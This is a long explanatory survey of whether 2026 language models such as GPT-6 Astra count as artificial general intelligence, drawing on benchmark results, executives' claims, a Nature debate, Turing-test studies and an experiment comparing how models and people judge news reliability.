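# Do current large language models count as artificial general intelligence? The evidence from coding, law, cooking and business planning

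## What is being claimed, and about which systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and which humans to use for comparison. For decades this disagreement mattered little, because each program did only one kind of task. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, do many kinds. The same model can explain how to rescue a split sauce, write a program, draft a contract and plan a new company. Some researchers hold that competence across such different tasks already is general intelligence. Others point to the errors these models keep making, above all in programming, as evidence that their understanding is shallow. A third view is that current models are general, but unevenly so.

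### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Its developers adjust these settings by training instead of writing rules by hand. The basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. Doing this well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Developers now usually train on images too, and add a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces what worked.

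On its own, an LLM takes in text or images and puts out text. It cannot open a file or search a court database. The software around it, called the harness, does that. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness executes the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. The harness also determines how much of its own earlier work the model sees. A model that pursues a goal through many rounds of this loop is an agent. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier systems suggested actions to a person, whereas an agent fills in the form or updates the customer record itself.

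A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Since a model needs a harness to take most modern benchmarks, the score reflects both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can change the score greatly. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, keeping the network and effort setting the same. The model scored 62.7% with one and 98.6% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the lower-scoring harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

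ARC Prize publishes both figures, which leaves open which one describes "the model". The lower one allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the higher one shows what Astra does with the memory features its maker built for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, had already distinguished fair from unfair help. He accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer, but not a harness that someone built for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format. Part of the credit for a score achieved with such a harness would belong to the engineers.

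Comparing models with people makes the matter harder. Someone playing a puzzle game remembers the last move unaided, and a practising lawyer has a research database, so a model without such memory or a database is at an odd disadvantage. Tools can also give the model an advantage. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and execute its own code, which the human testers could not do, and the foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. "Astra does this as well as a person" may therefore be true of the model with its tools and false of the model alone. OpenAI also warns on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the tested versions may give slightly different output from the one customers use in ChatGPT.

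### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is much older than the systems people now apply it to. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a piece about automated military industry and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers planning a book on machines with broad abilities could not agree on a title. They rejected "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished his master's degree and would later co-found the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list, and the group settled on it in 2002. They learned of Gubrud's earlier use only around 2005. This account is a journalist's retelling long after the event, so its finer details may be unreliable.

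The reason for coining the term is better documented. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls that some researchers thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. They wanted a name for the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the new name as a pejorative that implied everyone else's work was unimportant. She adds that many of the narrow projects later helped the field advance.

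### Three neighbouring questions

The claim that current systems are AGI concerns what they can do now, so it is separate from the forecast that scaling, meaning more computing power and data for the same kind of model, will lead to AGI. A person can deny that Astra qualifies but expect its successor to, or accept that Astra qualifies but expect progress to stall.

Consciousness is also a separate matter. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. No test of contract drafting could settle that, and a system might do a lawyer's work whether or not it is conscious.

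People also confuse AGI with superintelligence, the ability to outdo all humans. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but, in his view, general. OpenAI has at times blurred the distinction by describing AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans are meant, what the AI must be smarter at, and with which tools.

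### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its written announcement, the company claimed the best results yet in operating a computer, software engineering, science and professional work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the AGI claim in a press briefing instead. He told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra meets the definition.

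Reports differ on whether this was the company's position or one executive's. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) attributed to OpenAI itself the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Brockman's own answers fit the second account better. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had now officially declared AGI, he sidestepped the question and replied that AGI is not a sharp threshold that anyone can measure mathematically. He described it to the *Financial Times* as almost a spiritual concept.

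Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, a finding by OpenAI's board that the company had reached AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. Huxiu reports that the two companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates in April 2026, so by September a declaration of AGI no longer had financial consequences between them. OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about how close they were. Huxiu reports that in the days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI before the end of 2026, while chief research officer Mark Chen said it was 80% of the way there. Altman had also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

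Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. His post also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were about to come online. It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, in March, he cited the popularity of AI agents. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone, already reached for certain tasks. The title of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points to his commercial interest. That interest does not make him wrong, but his post adds nothing to the evidence because it contains no test result and no definition of AGI.

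Outside researchers objected. Johnson does not think the public evidence shows AGI, because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, also asked for a clear definition and proof that Astra meets it, according to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the term includes the word "general".

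ARC Prize had the most direct evidence. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra on OpenAI's launch page as a step change in performance, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the foundation's puzzle games are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes another co-founder, Mike Knoop, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

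Ben Goertzel, a veteran of the original AGI community, told Musser that he had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, faster but without a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn. Agüera y Arcas also disagrees with Brockman, but because he thinks AGI arrived years before September 2026. He and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in a 2023 essay, based on much weaker models.

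The Next Web reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model presents false statements as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed such shifts to rerunning evaluations under slightly different conditions to get the best score. That may or may not explain these changes, but a developer's launch-day numbers are closer to a best case than to what an ordinary user should expect.

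The question also probably doesn't concern Astra alone. OpenAI's table included the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside firm's composite of many benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2, barely above the 60.9 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind three models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the best of which scored 65.7. Astra was well ahead on some of the individual tests, but anyone who claims that it became AGI in September, and that the other models had not, has to say which ability made the difference. Brockman suggested it was the ability to use a computer through the same screens and menus that people use.

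### Later models

OpenAI abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog roundup, lists new flagships from the three large American laboratories that November: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, several of Google's Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, considers whether it is AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* and answers "almost". He defines AGI as matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer, and concedes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most of the work in most actual jobs. He calls the result "jagged" AGI because the model is far above human level on some tasks and below it on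 others that people find no harder. In his experience, the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. This is one expert user's judgement from his own trials, and other users were less enthusiastic about that month's releases. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful, and kept working mostly with an older Claude model.

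### Why code, law, cooking and business planning

No small set of tasks can represent all of human cognition, and these four leave out a lot, such as teaching a class or calming a frightened child. They are a useful sample because mistakes come to light in very different ways in each.

A programmer can run code and see within seconds whether it works. AI developers can automate this check and repeat it millions of times, which makes programming unusually well suited to training by trial and error. We would therefore expect models to be strong at programming, which makes any errors that remain especially interesting. However, tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

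Legal work must rest on statutes and decided cases that exist and support the point at issue. An invented case can look exactly like a real one. Anyone with a database can find out that a case does not exist, but it takes legal judgement to see that a real case does not support the argument a brief cites it for.

A business plan can be fluent, complete and persuasive to every reader, and it may still take a year on the market to find out that nobody wants the product. Even then, the result doesn't reliably show how good the plan was, because luck also affects whether a business succeeds. Reviewers who score a plan when it is written are grading the document rather than the business.

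Cooking is a physical task, so a model can give sound advice on a stew without being able to make one. Under an old proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine would count as AGI only if it could enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, describes the general pattern that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and that the term came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Under that kind of definition, only the cooking advice counts. At the September launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract, building a game and searching for food, but not cooking.

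## The case that broad competence is already general intelligence

### One model, many tasks

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. SYSTRAN only translated, and Deep Blue only played chess. The 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, contrasts these programs with LLMs. A narrow system does one task, or a set of tasks that its engineers chose in advance, and much of the work of building it goes into collecting and labelling examples of each task. In their view, adding tasks to the set doesn't make the system general, because it still does only what its engineers thought of.

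ChatGPT and its contemporaries let users set a new task by describing it, sometimes with a few worked examples. The model picks up the task from the prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. In their essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. To answer "love" and "hate", a model has to apply a rule it has just read. Models can therefore attempt any task a person can describe, not only those in their training data. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also consider the models general across topics, languages and kinds of input, such as text, images and sound, but their argument relies mainly on in-context learning.

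Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that the models of 2023 made many mistakes, including invented citations and court cases, biases and errors in simple arithmetic. They compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, with little memory, but its operators could program it with sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a generality that earlier calculating machines lacked. Later computers improved on that generality. The two men expect people to look back on the first LLMs in the same way.

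The comparison shows that a machine can be general and still bad at much of its work. It doesn't show that LLMs are general, because generality has an exact definition for computers but not for intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing proved that one machine, given suitable instructions, can carry out any computation that any other machine of the same type can. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied this idea of universality to intelligence. Nobody has proved that a system able to follow instructions in English can do every intellectual task.

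The evidence therefore has to come from what the models do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that LLMs perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in language and measure the result. Fixing a bug in a program meets these conditions, and so does answering a question about a recipe, if cooks can agree on how to mark the answer. Running a company mostly doesn't, since much of the work is not a matter of answering questions.

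Programming is well suited to training by trial and error, so a high score in it may partly reflect heavy practice, which is also how narrow systems became good at their tasks. The best support for the essay's argument comes from tasks that no developer trained the model to do.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a more explicit argument about more capable models. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin is a machine learning researcher, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. All are at the University of California San Diego. Their article is a Comment, an opinion piece the journal invited, so it reports no new experiment.

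They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. Humans are the clearest example. A pocket calculator lacks general intelligence, however well it calculates. They argue that we can be sure of both cases without knowing exactly where the boundary lies.

Chen and colleagues consider perfection, mastery of every kind of task, a human way of thinking, and superhuman ability unnecessary for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California. People would fail some of these requirements too, since specialists make mistakes in their own fields and no individual can do everything. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

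Some researchers dispute the assumption that humans have general intelligence, because they think it doesn't exist at all. Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Easwaran considers setting it aside the important step in the whole argument. If he is right, calling either a person or a model "generally intelligent" may be a mistake. But the two could still be alike in the range of things they do, and most of the dispute over Astra is about that likeness.

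Chen and colleagues think we should judge a machine's intelligence the way we judge another person's. With people, they write, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving," without looking inside the person's head. No single test is conclusive, so we rely on evidence that accumulates over many observations.

Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers. They think it would be unfair to demand a revolutionary discovery of a machine when very few people ever make one. In their view, general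 intelligence is the best explanation of the whole record, as it would be if a person had produced it.

The expert tier covers both olympiad problems and competent practical reasoning, but only the olympiads have a marking scheme and a medal boundary. Practical reasoning is what matters most for a lawyer choosing which argument to run or a founder deciding what to drop from a plan, and a sceptic can doubt that models are competent at it while accepting every medal.

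The definition is also ambiguous. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" could mean the tasks that one ordinary person can do, or the tasks that people can do between them. No individual meets the wider standard. Since Chen and colleagues defend their case by pointing out what individuals can't do, they need the narrower one. But under the narrower standard, a system could be as general as a person and still be unable to do many things that most people can, because its gaps would be different from a person's.

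Several readers noticed this kind of shift. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises the Comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", but treats the question itself as the bigger problem. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human abilities and then dismiss the demand for one of them, control of a body, as a bias in favour of humans. A reader could accept that LLMs are intelligent across many fields without accepting that they can do almost everything a person can do with their mind.

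### What the Turing test result adds

In 1950, Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. As background to the Comment, Erika Johnson presents a recent pass reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). This Bergen is the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment.

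The participants were 126 undergraduates from the researchers' university and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes before choosing. Because every choice was between a machine and a real person, a score of 50% would mean interrogators did no better than guessing.

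Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, scored 56%. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine. It scored 23%.

The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that description, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%, even though the prompt still told them they were in a Turing test and that their goal was to seem human. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions. But they conclude that the models could not easily work out for themselves which behaviour would seem human. This finding is awkward for an argument about flexible intelligence, since we might expect a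 person with the same goal to work out some of this alone.

Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Llama's score was not reliably different from chance, and GPT-5's was only just above it, but both models passed.

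Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the shorter games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a participant was human, so a model with more knowledge than any individual has to hide it to pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and should count as only one kind of evidence about intelligence.

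So the 73% result strongly supports the lowest of the three tiers, adequate conversation. It is almost no evidence of whether GPT-4.5 could draft a sound contract. Chen and colleagues can accept this limitation because the rest of their case relies on expert work. It is a problem only for people who think passing the Turing test is enough.

### Parrots, world models and the Oracle of Delphi

Critics have called LLMs "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, the models recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Erika Johnson describes the objection as including a prediction that such a system must fail on truly new problems. This prediction is testable. If a model solves problems that its training data could not have contained, either the prediction is false or recombining patterns can achieve much more than the name suggests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply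 along these lines, arguing that researchers can test a model's understanding the way teachers test a student's, with questions it hasn't seen.

Deciding what counts as a new problem is difficult. A problem can have new numbers and a familiar method, and models have read far more worked solutions than any student. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn that developers often tune models to the exact types of question in an exam. Leon Bergen also told Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Without one, it is hard to tell how far a correct answer depended on similar training data. Success on new problems refutes the claim that models can only repeat what they have read, but researchers have to establish field by field how far the models' understanding extends.

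A related objection is that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things behave. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a system that can predict what higher heat would do to a custard has some model of custard, even if it has never seen one.

Ali Hasan, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, objects that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written answers convince Chinese speakers that he knows the language. Searle argued that the man understands none of these answers. If Searle is right, correct predictions are not enough for understanding, but Chen and colleagues have in effect chosen a definition under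 which they are.

Even under their definition, one correct prediction is weak evidence of a reliable world model. Someone who knows how custard behaves will give the same answer however the question is worded. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another that a person would consider equivalent. Such a system's predictions depend on the phrasing as well as the facts, so it is fair to call its world model unreliable. A useful test would vary both the circumstances and the wording.

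The objection about agency is that LLMs don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues agree, and add that even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare LLMs to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but speaks only when asked, which they say would still be intelligent.

Will Conner, also writing on Daily Nous, finds the reply too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations, and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle example shows at most that a system without these abilities can be intelligent, not that its intelligence is general.

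People disagree partly because they use "agency" to mean different things. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, define it as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A coding agent has some of that capacity even when a person chose its task. It may also take little to turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. If the model can reliably answer "what should I do next?", a harness can carry out its answers. The model may have to set smaller goals as it works, such as finding out why a test fails. It doesn't decide whether the program is worth writing, but an employee who works only on assigned tasks may not decide that either.

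This defence of the oracle works only if the answers stay good over many steps, including after something unexpected goes wrong. Chai and Railton also say that agency can give a system abilities that passive systems lack. A system that can run a program and see it fail may find a fault it would have missed by reading the code.

Chen and colleagues answer other objections more briefly. They compare hallucinations with human false memories, say that slow learning doesn't make the resulting skill less real, and deny that intelligence needs a body.

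### What people used to mean by AGI

Another argument for the same conclusion relies on the history of the term "AGI", which researchers adopted to contrast with single-task programs. An LLM that can discuss a contract, debug a program and suggest a substitute for buttermilk is not a single-task program. If it would have counted as AGI when the term was new, refusing it the name now looks like changing the standard after it has been met.

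*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument using four criteria that its author says he would have given for AGI in 2018. AGI would think, including in new ways; make plans for actions that nobody had envisioned; achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it set for itself; and be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He considers the first three hard to deny for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the leading models of that month. Only the fourth seems debatable to him, because neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich, and he blames that more on the harness than on the model.

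He calls the result "minimum viable AGI", general enough for the name to be useful, but concedes that people often use the term to mean a machine that also keeps learning as it works, perceives the world through every sense and can control a robot. His criteria are also easier to meet than they look. They require a meaningful attempt at most tasks, and an attempt can be meaningful even if it fails, as when a model drafts a persuasive legal brief based on a case that doesn't exist.

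He also reconstructed these criteria eight years later, after seeing what the models could do. Readers complained that he gave no examples to support the first three, and he replied that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI. The post is good evidence of how an experienced user saw the models, but weak evidence of what researchers meant in 2018.

Other readers remembered the old meaning differently. One took AGI to mean a program that can do any task a human can do by operating a computer, and proposed that it must outperform half of the human participants on every task anyone can define. The reader argued that a single exception would make the system narrow, because "narrow" already means good at some things and not others, so "general" has to mean no exceptions. Another replied that the term has many definitions and that most people pick it up from context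 without learning an exact one.

That reply exposes the main weakness in the goalpost argument. Changing a standard is unfair when both sides have agreed on it, but before 2020 there was no agreed, testable definition of AGI. There were exact proposals, including one from 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that Easwaran considers the best case for a universal notion of intelligence. It scores a system by its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Nobody can calculate that score exactly, and the definition sets no level at which a system becomes AGI.

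Some changes of standard are reasonable, because a test is often a proxy for something harder to measure, and a proxy can stop working. In 1950, a machine that couldn't reason was unlikely to pass for a person. Jones and Bergen note that computers have since become good at logic and arithmetic, while people increasingly look to social behaviour for what is distinctively human. Someone who once proposed the Turing test as a sign of general intelligence may now want more because they have learned more about what the test measures.

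The complaint does have force against a critic who names a task, sees a model do it, and immediately names another without explaining why the first mattered. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that some of the reluctance to call current models general intelligence comes from loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, or worry about the economic consequences. They also list healthy scepticism about the tests. Critics can have all of these motives and still be right, so their objections still need an answer.

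The old usage shows that the affirmative side hasn't invented a new meaning to suit current products. LLMs qualify under one ordinary early sense of the term, which meant the opposite of a single-task program. Whether they qualify under the stricter senses, which were equally available, depends on how well they do the tasks.

### What the argument needs

The case depends first on which human standard we use for "sufficient". If the standard is an individual, with a few strengths and many gaps, the best LLMs have a strong claim, because no individual can work in as many fields. If it is a competent practitioner in each field, the claim depends on details such as whether a lawyer would have to redo the brief. If it is everything people can do collectively, no human would pass either. Chen and colleagues have good reason to reject perfection as the standard, but their argument doesn't show that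 we should use an individual judged mainly on breadth instead. People who ask whether a model is AGI often want to know whether they can hand it a job, which requires the practitioner standard.

The case also depends on behaviour being adequate evidence of intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a method won't work, and a system that passes a well-designed test proves the critic wrong. A prescriptive critic demands that an intelligent system be built in a certain way, whatever it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this demand. They say that if an unintelligent system passes a test, we should improve the test.

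Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, disagrees in his comment on Daily Nous. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference has to take account of everything else we know. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to look more closely after learning that skilled people had spent years making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelf. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should change what we conclude from the text. Maudlin also says that output alone could never be enough to show intelligence, since a vast table of stored answers could in principle produce the same output.

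Treating people and models alike is a problem even if one doesn't go as far as he does. When a person passes a law exam, we assume they can handle related tasks that weren't on it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that this assumption often fails for models. According to The Yale Review, a person's skill at one task often predicts similar skills, but an AI system's does not. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for LLMs, but each piece of evidence supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a model.

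The affirmative side can answer this difficulty with more tests. If a good exam result doesn't guarantee good legal work, researchers can test the legal work itself, reword the questions, and do the same for code, recipes and business plans. Testing more of the range directly would leave them less to assume. It would not persuade Maudlin, who thinks no amount of output would be enough.

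## The case that success on many tasks is not general intelligence

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two kinds of objection to calling LLMs AGI, which critics often conflate. The empirical objection is that the models don't perform well enough, because they fail on unfamiliar tasks or succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. Better results would answer this objection. Maudlin makes the other kind, arguing that no level of performance would be enough because intelligence also depends on how a system arrives at its answers.

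In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about future progress rather than whether existing models already counted as AGI. Still, someone who believed AGI had already arrived would probably not have given that answer, which suggests that most respondents didn't think the models of the day qualified. We can't tell from the figure whether they thought the models performed too poorly or thought performance was the wrong criterion.

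### The reply in *Nature*

In 2026, *Nature* published *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a short reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus to the Comment by Chen and colleagues. Their longer online piece, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. It accuses Chen and colleagues of replacing this standard with a weaker one, success on well-known tests. Capraro's summary, which New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces, adds that the same output can come from totally different processes.

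The historical part of this argument is the weakest. The definitions it relies on, starting with Legg and Hutter's, date from 2007 and later, when the term "artificial general intelligence" was already several years old. But a later standard can still be the right one. Anyone who wants to give work to a model has good reason to ask how it handles situations nobody tested.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection to benchmarks is stronger. They say that developers, who have a financial interest in high scores, increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial examples that closely resemble them. A high score may then be poor evidence that a model can do slightly different tasks. They cite medical tests in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, so the models were probably not using that information. Yet minor changes to the questions made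 the models unstable. The Turing test has a similar weakness. Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot, reportedly passed a version of it by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges.

They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because it is a projection and because a technology's effect on an economy also depends on prices, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise.

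Proofs of open mathematical problems look like better evidence that the models are generally intelligent, since a model can't train on an answer that doesn't exist. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply, crediting the mathematician Terence Tao, that the proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős came mostly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. Some of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. A research paper on AI solutions to Erdős problems, quoted by a reader in the philosophers' discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, supports this. An offhand remark in a 1981 article had already settled one of the problems, apparently without its authors noticing. Still, much human research also recombines known techniques, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues were writing in February 2026, seven months before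 Astra.

Complaints about performance can go out of date quickly. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernie Davis answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig by listing things the models of that year couldn't do reliably, such as counting, multiplying five-digit numbers and following the rules of chess. They wrote that a nine-year-old could multiply better. A model whose harness lets it run code now multiplies numbers of that size exactly. Their complaint that models make things up still applies to Astra, which hallucinates by OpenAI's own figures. In both 2023 and 2026, Marcus was asking for reliability and cited particular failures as evidence that models lacked it.

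### How models and people judged the news

The main experiment behind the claim about unlike processes comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru, Nudo, Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They gave six LLMs the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, whose experts rate news sites on factual accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly called 32% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models misjudged reliable outlets more often when they were right-leaning.

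Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the outlets' web addresses. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage. So the models did not need to read the page for most of their apparent judgement. They may have been recalling what their training data said about each outlet, although people who know a newspaper's reputation also often judge it without reading that day's edition.

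For a direct comparison covering 27 Italian-language outlets, the researchers had 50 volunteers and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them by importance, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and judged the outlet reliable or unreliable. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and often placed it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

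This is good evidence that models and people can use different criteria, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that the models' judgement is worse. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable outlet, though they rejected many reliable ones, and their attention to ownership is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Loru and colleagues suggest that people ranked accuracy first because of deliberate reasoning and the models did so because of word associations, but the rankings alone can't show that.

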